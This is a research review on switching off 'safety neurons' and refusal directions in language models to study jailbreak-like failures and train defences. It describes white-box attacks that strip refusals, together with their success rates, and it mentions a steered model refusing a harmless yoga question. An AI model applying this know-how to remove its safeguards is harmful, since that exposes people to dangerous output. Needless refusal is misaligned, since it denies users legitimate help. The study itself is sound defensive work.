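# Whether switching off safety neurons reveals realistic failures of safety-tuned language models

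## What is switched off, and what would make a failure realistic?

Large language models learn to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in large collections of text, much of it from the web. Some of that text contains instructions for fraud, malware and violence, and a model trained on it can reproduce such material on request. Developers therefore add a later stage of training, called safety tuning, to teach the model to refuse harmful requests and still answer harmless ones. Refusing a harmless request is called over-refusal.

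In 2024 several groups reported that deleting a small share of a model's components removes most of its refusals and leaves its other abilities largely unaffected. Some researchers now deliberately switch off a small set of neurons, collect the harmful requests that the damaged model answers and the intact one refuses, and train the model on those failures. Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Moving the Safety Barrier*, present switching off neurons as a simulation of a targeted attack. How well it simulates one depends on what they switch off and on what "realistic" means.

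### Training a model to refuse

Much safety tuning uses preference pairs. A preference pair is a request with two responses, one marked as better and one as worse. For a harmful request the better response is usually a refusal and the worse one complies. The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, fits a separate reward model to such pairs and then trains the language model to score well on it. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, did away with the separate reward model. Their method, DPO, works with the shift $m$ that training has caused in the log-probability of a response:

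$$m(x,y) = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

It then minimises a loss that compares the shifts of the two responses in each pair:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,m(x,y_w) - m(x,y_l)\,]\big)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is the request, $y_w$ the better response, $y_l$ the worse one, $\mathcal{D}$ the set of pairs and $\mathbb{E}$ the average over those pairs. $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training, with weights $\theta$, gives to response $y$. $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same probability under a frozen reference model, usually a copy taken before DPO began. The logistic function $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The positive constant $\beta$ sets how heavily the method penalises drift from the reference model. Li and colleagues use 0.1.

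The shift is positive if training has made a response more likely than it was under the reference, and negative if less likely. The loss falls as the gap between the two shifts widens in favour of the better response. At the start the model and its reference are identical, so the gap is zero and every pair has a loss of log 2, about 0.69. Each update then makes $y_w$ more likely and $y_l$ less likely, with most weight on the pairs that the model currently ranks wrongly. The formula uses the fact that if a model maximises some reward minus $\beta$ times its divergence from the reference, that reward must equal $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the request. This term cancels in a comparison of two responses to the same request, so the language model can serve as its own reward model.

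The ordinary DPO loss depends only on responses, so it doesn't constrain which internal parts of the model produce the refusal. Li and colleagues worry that training with it may therefore strengthen the same few parts that were already fragile.

### Neurons and ablation

Those parts sit in a transformer, the network design behind current language models. A transformer is a stack of layers. Each token has a running vector, the residual stream, and every layer adds two contributions to it. Attention brings in information from other tokens. The MLP (feed-forward) block transforms each token's vector on its own, and in many current models it has a gated form:

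$$\text{MLP}(h) = W_{\text{down}}^{\top}\big(\phi(W_{\text{gate}}\,h)\odot W_{\text{up}}\,h\big)$$

$W_{\text{gate}}$ and $W_{\text{up}}$ each expand the block's input vector $h$ into a longer vector, $\phi$ is a nonlinear activation function, $\odot$ multiplies the two longer vectors entry by entry, and $W_{\text{down}}$ maps the product back to the original size. *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (Shazeer, 2020) proposed this family of blocks. The PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen models adopted one of these blocks, SwiGLU (*Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?*, 2026).

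In this report, a neuron is one entry of that long product vector. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) use the same definition in *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models* and count 352,256 neurons in Llama 2 7B, with 11,008 in each of its 32 layers. If $a_j$ is the activation of neuron $j$ and $v_j$ is its row of $W_{\text{down}}$, the block's output is $\sum_j a_j v_j$, so each neuron adds a fixed vector scaled by an activation that depends on the input.

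Ablation sets $a_j$ to zero, which removes the term $a_j v_j$ from the sum. Li and colleagues zero the activations while the model runs. In *Addition by Subtraction*, Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026) instead zero the neuron's weights, which is called pruning. Both methods have the same effect in the usual gated block, because zeroing the neuron's row of $W_{\text{gate}}$ or $W_{\text{up}}$ makes the product zero for every input. Later layers then receive an altered residual stream, which changes their outputs too, so the effect on the final answer can go well beyond the missing term.

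Safety neurons are the neurons that a localisation method picks out as supporting refusal, after scoring every neuron in the model. Li and colleagues call their set a "safety route", but it is a list of neurons spread over many layers, and they have not traced any connections between them. An ablation failure is a harmful request that gets a safe response from the intact model but an unsafe one when the safety neurons are switched off.

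### The refusal direction

Neurons are not the only thing one can remove. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, ran chat models on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, averaged the residual-stream activations within each group, and subtracted:

$$r = \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}$$

They computed this difference at every layer and at several token positions, then kept the one vector, $r$, that best controlled refusal on held-out instructions. To remove this direction, they scaled $r$ to length one, giving $\hat r$, and replaced every residual-stream vector $h$ with $h - \hat r\,(\hat r^{\top}h)$. This nearly eliminated refusal in 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Adding $r$ induced refusal. For example, Gemma 7B refused to list the health benefits of yoga because the information could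 be dangerous, according to its response.

Ablating neurons removes everything the chosen neurons contribute, whether or not it relates to refusal. Removing the refusal direction deletes one component of the signal, whichever part of the network wrote it. Arditi and colleagues showed in a small Qwen model that attention heads also write to this direction, and neuron ablation leaves those heads in place. Two models damaged in these different ways could therefore answer the same forbidden request for different internal reasons.

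Later work suggests that refusal involves more than one direction. According to *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can each control refusal, and Zhao and colleagues separated a direction for harmfulness from one for refusal. A model may therefore still represent a request as harmful after a jailbreak has suppressed the refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports distinct directions for 11 kinds of refusal, though steering along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal. Arditi and colleagues had presented their single-direction result as an existence proof, and left open whether the direction represents refusal, harm or danger.

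### Attacks, and who decides that one has succeeded

A jailbreak prompt is a harmful request that someone has reworded or placed inside other text so that an unmodified model complies. A white-box attack reads or changes the model's weights or activations. Anyone can do this with an open-weight model, because its weights are free to download. Pruning neurons, removing the refusal direction and fine-tuning refusal away are white-box attacks.

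For both kinds, researchers report an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that get a response judged unsafe. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) also reports the rate of unsafe responses without an attack, since a model may already answer some of the requests. Li and colleagues count successes out of the 313 requests in StrongREJECT. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) built that set from requests that the major providers' latest models refused and that a person with internet access could answer within an hour. Low rates before any attack therefore partly result from this choice of requests.

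The choice of judge matters at least as much. The crudest judge is keyword matching, which counts any response without a stock refusal phrase as a success. Other judges are trained classifiers, or language models that score a response against written criteria. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested an attack that translates requests into less common languages. Its success rate was 96.0% with keyword matching and 2.7% with a language model applying StrongREJECT's criteria. They read 50 of the final responses from one of the three target models and found that 31 had merely translated the request back into English.

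Li and colleagues use the classifier Llama Guard 3 and add human review, which is worthwhile because automated judges can be unreliable. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares four such judges, including Llama Guard 3, with 6,642 human labels and finds that on average they are only slightly better than chance on the outputs of attacked models. This result probably overstates their usual error, because the labellers saw only responses that another judge had already flagged as harmful. The audit also included no attacks that alter a model's weights. But ablation can damage fluency as well as refusal, and a judge may mistake garbled text for compliance.

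Measured failure rates also depend on how many times the model is sampled and on the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer puts before the conversation. Nguyen and colleagues gave Llama 2 7B 50 unaltered harmful requests, 100 times each, and the stricter judge rated at least one response unsafe for half of the requests. A single refusal therefore doesn't show that the intact model would always refuse, and some ablation failures may be on requests it would eventually have answered anyway. Arditi and colleagues tested Llama 2 7B with the refusal direction removed, and attacks succeeded 22.6% of the time under its default system prompt and 79.9% without one. An attacker who has the weights can leave out the system prompt, so the higher figure is the relevant one in that case.

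Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) that two success rates are comparable only if they estimate comparable quantities under a stated threat model. They exclude attacks on a model's weights from their framework because those attacks need a different setup. The success rates for an ablated model and a jailbreak prompt may therefore not be comparable, even if both are measured on the same 313 requests.

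### Why refusal seemed to sit in few neurons

The idea that a few components are responsible for refusal goes back to two papers from 2024. In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) searched the Llama 2 chat models for weights that matter for refusing but not for general ability. Removing about 3% of the weights raised the attack success rate from 0 to over 90%, while average accuracy on six ordinary tasks stayed above 0.5, compared with 0.58 for the intact 7B model. When they removed the top-scoring safety weights without sparing those important for general ability, accuracy fell to about 0.35. Some weights therefore matter for both safety and ability, and they have to be spared if the model is to lose its refusals but keep most of its ability.

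Wei and colleagues use "neuron" to mean a single entry of a weight matrix, in attention as well as MLP blocks. One neuron in the sense defined above involves thousands of such entries, but readers often take the result as a finding about those neurons, partly because the word is the same. Wei and colleagues also judged success by keyword matching on 100 requests, so the 90% measures lost refusal phrases more directly than it measures harmful help. They also found evidence that safety does not depend on these weights alone. With about two thirds of the weights frozen, starting from the most safety-critical, fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples still produced a success rate of 0.89, against 0.94 with nothing frozen. They suggest that fine-tuning creates new pathways that bypass the original safety mechanism.

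Chen and colleagues did work with MLP neurons, but they added safety to a model instead of switching it off. They compared a model before and after safety training with DPO and ranked its neurons by how much their activations differed. They then copied the activations of the top 20,000 neurons, roughly 5% of the total (5.7% in Llama 2, 2.9% in Gemma), from the safety-trained model into the earlier one as it generated text. This restored over 90% of the safety gained in training. Copying the activations of the same number of random neurons in each layer had no effect.

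This is good evidence that a small set of neurons can be enough to restore safe behaviour. It is weaker evidence that switching those neurons off would destroy safe behaviour, because Chen and colleagues switched nothing off. Their safety training only rescaled activations inside the MLP blocks, so the difference between the two models had to lie there. Training all the weights might spread it more widely. Chen and colleagues also measured safety with a learned cost score, which does not translate into an attack success rate. The "3%" and "5%" figures that people cite together therefore describe different components, interventions and measures.

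### Three senses of "realistic"

An ablation failure might be realistic in the sense that the ablated neurons produce refusal in normal use. This is a claim about mechanism and doesn't involve an attacker. Ablation alone cannot establish it, because a model may need a component to refuse even if that component plays no part in deciding whether to refuse.

A failure might also be realistic in the sense that an attacker with the weights would cause it. If deleting the neurons breaks refusal, such an attacker can delete them, whatever the neurons ordinarily do. But this kind of realism also depends on whether the attacker would choose that method and find those neurons when other methods are available. Malicious fine-tuning is one alternative. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko place it outside their threat model, though they defend against pruning and against interventions on activations.

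Finally, a failure might be realistic in the sense that a jailbreak prompt would also cause it. This claim is the hardest to state precisely because ablation changes the model, while a jailbreak changes the request. Let $f_\theta(x)$ be the intact model's response to a plain harmful request, which is a refusal. Ablating a set of neurons $S$ yields $f_\theta^{-S}(x)$, which lets a researcher collect failures without rewording the request, but ordinary users of a hosted model never interact with the ablated model. A jailbreak yields $f_\theta(x')$, where $x'$ is the reworded request.

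"The same failure" then has to mean something looser than the same input to the same model. It could mean that ablation and the jailbreak prompt both break refusal on the same underlying requests, or that the jailbreak prompt reduces the activity of the neurons that ablation sets to zero. It could also mean that training on ablation failures protects against jailbreak prompts. A developer would care most about this third meaning, but it is the weakest evidence about mechanism, because such training might strengthen refusal in general and so help against prompts that never affected those neurons.

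## How are safety neurons found, and do the methods agree?

All three senses of "realistic" depend on which neurons go into the set $S$. Switching off each neuron in turn and counting the refusals that fail would take about 35 million responses for a test with 100 requests on Llama 2 7B, which has 352,256 neurons. It would also miss neurons that matter only in combination. Researchers therefore give every neuron a score that takes little compute and keep the highest scorers, but the scores they use measure quite different things.

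### Comparing harmful and harmless requests

Li and colleagues run the model on a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, then compare how strongly each neuron responds. They use two scores from SafeNeuron, an earlier defence by Wang and colleagues. Effect size divides the gap between the neuron's two average activations by their spread:

$$\text{ES}_{l,j}=\frac{\Delta a_{l,j}}{\sigma^{p}_{l,j}},\qquad \Delta a_{l,j}=\bar a^{\,u}_{l,j}-\bar a^{\,s}_{l,j}$$

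Here $\bar a^{\,u}_{l,j}$ and $\bar a^{\,s}_{l,j}$ are the average activations of neuron $j$ in layer $l$ on unsafe and safe requests, and $\sigma^{p}_{l,j}$ is the pooled standard deviation, roughly the typical variation within each set. The safety activation shift compares the same gap with the gaps of the other neurons in that layer:

$$\text{SAS}_{l,j}=\frac{\Delta a_{l,j}-m_l}{s_l}$$

where $m_l$ and $s_l$ are the mean and standard deviation of the gap across all neurons in layer $l$. (Both denominators also contain a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.)

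Suppose a neuron has an average activation of 1.2 on unsafe requests and 0.3 on safe ones, with a pooled standard deviation of 0.25. The gap between the two averages is 0.9, so the effect size is 0.9 / 0.25 = 3.6, above the cut-off of 3.0 that Li and colleagues use. If the gaps across its layer have a mean of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.4, the neuron's activation shift is (0.9 − 0.05) / 0.4 ≈ 2.1, just above their cut-off of 2.0.

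The toy neuron passes both tests but needs to pass only one, because Li and colleagues take the union of the two lists, even though they write that a safety neuron should have both properties. If the toy neuron were noisier, with a pooled deviation of 0.6, its effect size would fall to 1.5, but it would still qualify on activation shift. Another neuron with a gap of 0.1 and a deviation of 0.03 would qualify on effect size alone, although its response hardly changes in absolute terms.

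The activation shift is also measured relative to other neurons in the same layer. If the gaps in a layer followed a bell curve, about 2.3% of its neurons would exceed the cut-off of 2.0 even if the layer played no part in refusal. In Llama 2 7B, that would be about 250 neurons per layer. So when a set selected this way is spread over many layers, the scoring rule may be part of the reason. The size of the set is also a choice. When Li and colleagues attack a finished model, they drop the cut-offs and draw alternately from the two ranked lists until they have about 3,700 neurons.

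Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *NeuronGuard*, use a classifier instead. At each layer they train a logistic classifier to tell 750 harmful requests from 750 harmless ones by the layer's activations $h_l(x)$:

$$\hat y_l(x)=\sigma(W_l^{\top}h_l(x)+b_l)$$

$W_l$ contains one weight per neuron, $b_l$ is a constant, and $\hat y_l(x)$ is the estimated probability that request $x$ is harmful. In each layer, Gao and colleagues select the 5% of neurons with the largest weights. They repeat the selection every 200 training steps because training changes which neurons help distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.

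A neuron's classifier weight, unlike its effect size, depends on the other neurons in the layer. If a second neuron rises and falls with the toy neuron, the classifier can split the weight between them or give it all to one. Because a layer in these models has thousands of neurons and the classifier is fitted to only 1,500 requests, many weight vectors could separate the two groups perfectly. The ranking then depends partly on which of them the fitting procedure produces.

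### Comparing a model before and after safety training

Chen and colleagues keep the text the same and change the model. Both the model before safety training and the model after it read a request followed by the earlier model's response. The change score is the root mean square difference between a neuron's activations in the two models:

$$\text{Change}_{l,j}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(a^{\text{before}}_{l,j}(t)-a^{\text{after}}_{l,j}(t)\big)^2}$$

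where $t$ runs over all $T$ response tokens in the data. Squaring discards the sign, so a neuron can rank high because training turned it up or because training turned it down. The score isn't divided by the neuron's usual variation either, so a small relative change in a very active neuron can outrank a large relative change in a quiet one.

This comparison finds whatever the training changed, and safety training changes more than refusal. When Chen and colleagues trained other models on helpfulness data and scored their neurons the same way, about 15,000 of the 20,000 neurons in a safety set were also among the top neurons for helpfulness. Two random sets of that size in Llama 2 would share about 1,100. But the two kinds of training affect the shared neurons differently. Copying the helpfulness model's activations for those neurons into the safety-trained model made it more helpful and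 less safe.

### Estimating a neuron's effect on refusal

None of the scores so far involves the refusal itself. Xie, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Neuron of Failure*, start from it. They pair each harmful request with a written refusal and compute the refusal loss $\mathcal{L}$, which is low when the model finds that refusal likely. They then estimate how much the loss would rise if a neuron's activation $a$ were zero:

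$$\text{Taylor}_{l,j}=\text{average of }\max\!\Big(0,\;-a_{l,j}\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial a_{l,j}}\Big)$$

The average is taken over tokens and requests. The derivative is the slope of the loss as the activation changes, and multiplying it by $-a$ estimates how much the loss would change if the activation were set to zero, assuming the slope stays constant. If the toy neuron has an activation of 1.2 and a slope of −0.5, the predicted rise in loss is 0.6. If the slope is zero, the Taylor score is zero but the effect size is still 3.6, because a neuron can respond strongly to harmful requests without influencing the reply.

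The Taylor score is computed without harmless requests, so it can be high for neurons that support ordinary English as well as for neurons that support refusal. The model needs both kinds to write "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that", and removing either kind raises the loss.

Liu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Perturbation Probing*, concentrate on the first token of the reply. Refusals tend to open with words such as "I" or "Sorry" and compliant answers with "Sure" or "Here". Just before it writes a token, the model gives each candidate a score called a logit. Liu and colleagues take the average logit of a few refusal tokens minus the average logit of a few compliance tokens. This difference corresponds to a fixed direction $d$ in the residual stream, so the neuron's output vector $v_j$ has a fixed coupling to it, $c_j = d\cdot v_j$. They then alter the request, for instance by misspelling its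 sensitive words, and record how much the neuron's activation changes. The signed importance is the product:

$$I_j=c_j\,\big(a_j(\tilde x)-a_j(x)\big)$$

where $\tilde x$ is the altered request. Suppose that the toy neuron has a coupling of 0.4 and that its activation falls from 1.2 to 0.5 after the misspelling. Its importance is then 0.4 × (−0.7) = −0.28, so the change in this neuron lowers the refusal side by 0.28 logits. A neuron needs both a response and a coupling to score well. To rank neurons over many requests, Liu and colleagues take the root mean square of these products, which removes their sign, and keep the top 50.

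Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron*, come closest to the brute-force test. They use "neuron" for any row or column of a weight matrix, in attention as well as MLP blocks. A neuron $n$ qualifies if its removal changes the layer's output $h_l$ by at least a threshold $\epsilon$ for every request $x$ in a harmful set $X$:

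$$\big\lVert h_l^{\setminus n}(x)-h_l(x)\big\rVert_2\ge\epsilon\quad\text{for all }x\in X$$

For an MLP neuron, the change is $|a_j|\,\lVert v_j\rVert$, the size of its contribution regardless of its effect. This rule has no harmless set for comparison, so it would probably select neurons that are highly active on all text. However, Zhao and colleagues report that switching off the selected neurons reduces the models' general ability only slightly, which suggests that such neurons don't dominate the set.

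All of these methods score neurons one at a time or jointly within a single layer. This works if the neurons' effects add up. Liu and colleagues tested this by switching off pairs of neurons. In Qwen3-4B, the joint effect differed from the sum of the separate effects by about 2%, among pairs with a measurable effect. In Llama 3.1 8B, the difference was about 6% for neurons in the same layer and 26% for neurons in different layers.

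### How much the selected set depends on choices

Liu and colleagues also describe in the most detail how changing one choice changes the set of safety neurons found. Each row below compares two sets of 50 neurons.

| What differs between the two sets | Neurons in common |
|---|---|
| A different random half of the requests | 47 |
| Two compliance tokens instead of five | 39–43 |
| How the request is altered | 31–36 |
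| Suicide-related requests instead of general harmful ones | 33 |
| Three refusal tokens instead of one | 27 |
| An entirely different refusal token | 15 |
| Which token of the refusal phrase is scored (Llama 3.1 8B) | 1–5 |

Two random sets of 50 from Qwen3-4B's 350,208 neurons would almost never share a neuron, so chance does not explain any of these overlaps. But the overlaps differ greatly in size, because the set depends little on the sample of requests and heavily on the definition of refusal. Liu and colleagues regard the overlap of 15 as expected, because a different token defines a different behaviour. But the opening word makes no difference to whether a user has been refused, so the set might be better described as the neurons that favour a particular opening.

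The suicide-related set also lacks the most important neuron in the general safety set, which ranks below 500th for suicide-related requests. A researcher who localises safety neurons using a broad mix of harmful requests may therefore switch off neurons that matter little for one kind of harm and leave on others that matter a lot. The neurons found also vary by language. When Zhao and colleagues localised safety neurons separately in English, Italian, Chinese, Thai and Vietnamese, the sets typically overlapped by less than 30%.

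However, Chen and colleagues report an overlap above 95% between the safety neurons found in five training runs with different random seeds. This suggests that randomness in training has little effect on which neurons are found. It doesn't test the choices in the table, since all five runs used the same data and score.

### Comparing methods on the same model

Liu and colleagues compared signed importance with three gradient-based scores on six models. They switched off the top neurons under each score and measured how far the gap between refusal and compliance logits fell. With 50 neurons, signed importance did best only on Qwen3-4B, where the gap fell by 61%, against 52% for the best gradient score. Integrated gradients, which averages the slope over a range of activations, did best on four models, including both Llamas (49% against 34% on Llama 3.2 3B). On the smallest model, Qwen3.5-2B,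 the methods were about equal. With ten neurons, signed importance did best on two of the six models.

One of the gradient scores multiplies activation by gradient, as the Taylor score does, so its results are also a rough test of Xie and colleagues' approach. It did worse than signed importance on Qwen3-4B and better on both Llama models. No score is best on every model, and the ranking of scores on one model family is a poor guide to their ranking on another.

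Xie and colleagues compared selection criteria on Qwen2.5-7B by training a defence around the neurons each criterion selected and then attacking it. Selection by Taylor score gave a stronger defence than selection by activation, gradient, magnitude or chance, with 9 of 313 attacks succeeding. They also removed the top-ranked refusal neurons from the original model, rescoring as they went, and reached a preset level of damage to refusal after 183 neurons. That is 5% of the 3,700 neurons used in the standard effect-size and activation-shift attack. This suggests that the standard attack uses many more neurons than necessary, but a fair comparison would require measuring how many neurons must be removed using those two scores to reach the same level of damage.

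When Gao and colleagues replaced their classifier with SafeNeuron's selection, the success rate of a neuron-pruning attack on the trained model rose from 0.04 to 0.29. They attribute the rise to SafeNeuron selecting its neurons once and never updating them. But the swap also changed the scoring rule, so either change could be responsible.

These experiments compare the effects of switching off the neurons each method selects, but they don't check whether the methods select the same neurons. Switching off either of two sets could do equal damage even if the sets had no neurons in common, which would be likely if refusal had several bottlenecks. Evidence that two methods work about equally well therefore doesn't show that they have found the same neurons.

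### Where in the network refusal is found

The studies disagree about where safety neurons are, even in closely related models. Liu and colleagues find their 50 neurons in layers 29–35 of Qwen3-4B, the last fifth of the network. In Llama 2 7B, at least eight of the ten top neurons that Chen and colleagues list are in layers 26–30 of 32. But in the chat version of Llama 2 7B, Zhao and colleagues place 77% of the safety neurons in attention. Switching off the safety neurons in the first ten layers is enough to make refusal break down almost completely. When they start from the last layer instead, they have to switch off nearly all the safety neurons to get the same effect.

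Some of this disagreement comes from the methods. Chen and colleagues looked only at MLP neurons. Liu and colleagues score a neuron by its direct contribution to the first token, so if an early neuron works by changing later ones, its effect is attributed to them. Zhao and colleagues measure a neuron's effect on its own layer, so being far from the output doesn't lower an early neuron's score. Early layers might detect that a request is harmful while late layers choose the wording, which would make these results compatible. Gao and colleagues select 5% of every layer, so their results can't show whether safety neurons are concentrated in early or late layers.

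Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Localizing Safety Alignment*, copied parts of a safety-trained model's weights into a base model of the same design, rather than scoring neurons. They did this for two pairs of models and tested the hybrids on sets of 30 harmful prompts that the trained model refuses and the base model answers. In one pair, copying all MLP weights produced 19, 17 and 27 refusals on three benchmarks, while copying all attention weights produced 5, 2 and 10. MLP weights restored at least 2.7 times as many refusals as attention weights in every comparison. MLP blocks also hold most of the weights in these models, so copying them replaced more of the base model, which may account for part of the difference.

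Zong and colleagues then added MLP weights in blocks of four layers, each time choosing the block that restored the most refusals. Layers 8–11 came first in all six searches. These layers are later than the result of Zhao and colleagues might suggest, but much earlier than the layers with the highest MLP scores. The order of the remaining blocks varied with the benchmark. In five of the six searches, adding another block at some point reduced refusals, so the blocks' effects don't simply add up.

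The studies also disagree about what safety training changes. When Liu and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-7B before and after instruction training, every weight change above their threshold was in attention, and none of their 50 neurons had changed. They propose that training alters attention so that it sends safety signals through MLP neurons that already existed. That would explain how attention and MLP studies can both succeed, but it fits poorly with the transplants, in which copying MLP weights alone restored most of the refusals on several benchmarks. The two studies used different models with different training, and changes below the threshold may add up, so neither result settles the question for models in general.

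### Harm, topic or format?

A score based on two sets of requests reflects every difference between them. Li and colleagues take their unsafe requests from three collections of harmful prompts and their safe ones from NaturalReasoning, a collection of benign reasoning questions. These sets differ in subject as well as harmfulness, and probably also in phrasing, length and the kind of answer they call for. A neuron that responds to mentions of weapons or theft, or that becomes less active when a problem requires calculation, could pass both cut-offs without having any role in refusal.

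Suppose the toy neuron responds to break-ins and locks. Reasoning questions rarely mention these, so its average on safe requests was 0.3. Harmless questions about locksmithing might give an average of 1.1. If these questions were the safe set, the gap would shrink from 0.9 to 0.1 and the effect size from 3.6 to 0.4, and the neuron would drop off that list. Switching it off might still stop the model from refusing, because the model would no longer detect the request's topic.

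The other methods reduce this problem to varying degrees. Gao and colleagues draw their harmful and harmless requests from the same collection, BeaverTails, which should make the two sets more alike in style, though not necessarily in subject. Liu and colleagues compare a request with an altered copy of itself, so topic and format stay nearly constant. The alteration might lead their score to pick up neurons that react to misspelling, but 36 of the 50 neurons also appeared when they used a topic-matched change instead, so misspelling can't explain most of the set.

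The more direct remedy would be to compare harmful and harmless requests that use nearly the same words, such as how to kill a person and how to kill a computer process. Zong and colleagues used paired prompts to test their hybrids. In one model family, the MLP transplant that restored 19 of 30 refusals on harmful prompts also produced 11 refusals on 30 benign counterparts. In the other family it produced none, though the test used only five benign prompts. At least in the first family, then, the transplant partly carried over a reaction to how a request is worded.

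Even in perfectly matched pairs, a neuron that separates harmful requests from harmless ones could be detecting harm or driving refusal, because the model usually refuses the harmful request and answers the harmless one. To tell these apart, a researcher would also need harmful requests that the model answers and harmless ones that it refuses. A neuron that detects harm should respond to the first group, and a neuron that drives refusal should respond to the second.

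## What happens to refusal when the neurons are off?

In some models, refusal almost disappears. When Li and colleagues switched off about 3,700 neurons in Qwen2.5-7B, with no extra defence, unsafe responses to the 313 StrongREJECT requests rose from 14 to 279. In Qwen2.5-14B they rose from 5 to 270. Ying, Xu and colleagues (*Mask2Shield*, 2026) ran the same kind of attack with the code released for SafeNeuron and got identical counts for both models.

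Herring, Naviasky and Malhotra (2026), in *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search*, switched off far fewer neurons and counted refusals instead of unsafe responses. They recorded each neuron's activation at the last token of 100 harmful and 100 benign prompts, then chose the 0.1% of neurons whose average activation differed most between the two sets. They left out neurons that are highly active on nearly any text. In Qwen2.5-7B, this comes to about 530 neurons. With these neurons off, the model refused 2 of 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, down from 87.

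| Model | Unsafe of 313, Li and colleagues | Unsafe of 313, Ying and colleagues | Refusals per 100, Herring and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60 → 248 | 60 → 253 | 93 → 12 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 66 → 252 | 66 → 260 | 90 → 58 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14 → 279 | 14 → 279 | 87 → 2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 5 → 270 | 5 → 270 | – |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 8 → 210 | 2 → 265 | 90 → 34 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6 → 176 | 6 → 236 | 84 → 47 |
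| Phi-4 | 1 → 273 | 1 → 273 | – |
| Gemma 7B | 0 → 62 | 6 → 210 | – |

The largest disagreement is over Gemma 7B. The figure of 62 is probably too low, because Li and colleagues also report 211 for a version with light safety fine-tuning, and the same fine-tuning barely changed the result for any other model. A difference in set-up seems a more likely cause of the low figure than an unusually robust model.

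### Fifty neurons that change the wording

Liu and colleagues got a very different result when they switched off their 50 top-ranked neurons in Qwen3-4B, 0.014% of the total. They gave the model 520 harmful requests from the AdvBench collection. The format of its responses changed in 80% of cases, but it complied with only three requests. All three were about cybersecurity, and the responses still contained a disclaimer.

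In 296 cases the model replaced its stock refusal ("I'm unable to assist with that request") with a warning that the act is illegal and unethical, often followed by the legal consequences. These warnings give the user no more help than the stock refusal did. Liu and colleagues conclude that the 50 neurons control the form of a refusal but have little influence on whether the model refuses.

This conclusion is less secure than the three compliant answers suggest, because another 96 responses in Liu and colleagues' data fell into an "unclear" category. Some of these opened with the title of an article or the first lines of a story before changing course, and Liu and colleagues find them more worrying than the warnings. Counting all 96 as compliant would raise the total from 3 to 99, or 19%.

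In a smaller experiment on the same model, again with 50 neurons off, Liu and colleagues report that 12 of 14 refusals changed to compliance. They generated only 60 tokens per response, which is often too few to distinguish real help from a warning or an article that later changes course. The 86% compliance rate is hard to reconcile with the 0.6% rate unless the two counts measure different things. The smaller experiment probably measured whether the stock refusal had disappeared.

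### Lost refusals and harmful answers

A keyword judge would count most of the 296 warnings as lost refusals, while a judge that checks for harmful content would count them as refusals. The choice of judge could therefore explain much of the disagreement between the studies, and one experiment isolates the effect of that choice.

*Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, by a separate group (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), studied ten vision-language models, which accept images as well as text. The researchers selected between 48 and 130 units in each model. These units differ slightly from neurons in the sense used here, because the researchers counted the two branches of the gated block separately and included units in attention. They set each unit's activation to its average on safe requests instead of zero, so that later layers wouldn't get a signal unlike any they normally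 receive.

They then scored the responses to 200 text-only requests both with a list of refusal phrases and with GPT-4o. They told GPT-4o to count a response as a refusal if it offered only warnings or avoided the request.

| Model | Fall in refusal, keywords (points) | Fall in refusal, GPT-4o (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 23.5 | 2.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 28.0 | 4.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 28.0 | 16.5 |
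| Qwen3-VL-2B | 22.5 | 21.0 |

Keyword judging shows a similar effect in all four models. Judged by GPT-4o, Gemma 4 had mostly reworded its refusals, while Qwen3-VL-2B had mostly stopped refusing. However, the two judging methods gave nearly the same result for Gemma 4 on a second set of 472 requests, so a model that only rewords its refusals on one set of requests may stop refusing on another.

Herring and colleagues used a keyword judge to measure the refusal rates in the first table. They also had Llama 3.3 70B score the responses from 0 to 1 on the StrongREJECT criteria. On average, these scores rose by 6% for the four Llama models and 31% for the four Qwen models, while refusals fell by 54 and 67 percentage points, respectively. The gap between the rise in scores and the fall in refusals is even wider if the score increases are relative to low starting values.

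Many of the responses that no longer contained a refusal phrase must therefore have been mostly harmless. Some may have been warnings like those of Qwen3-4B. Others may have attempted an answer but stayed vague, since a model with one billion parameters can stop refusing and still lack the information needed to do what the user asks. Given Herring and colleagues' example request about picking a lock, the ablated Llama 3.2 1B began a guide and the ablated Qwen2.5-3B complied only in part.

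General damage to the model is a less likely reason for the low scores, because accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, stayed within one point of its original level and the text contained little repetition. But neither measure would detect a long answer that goes off topic.

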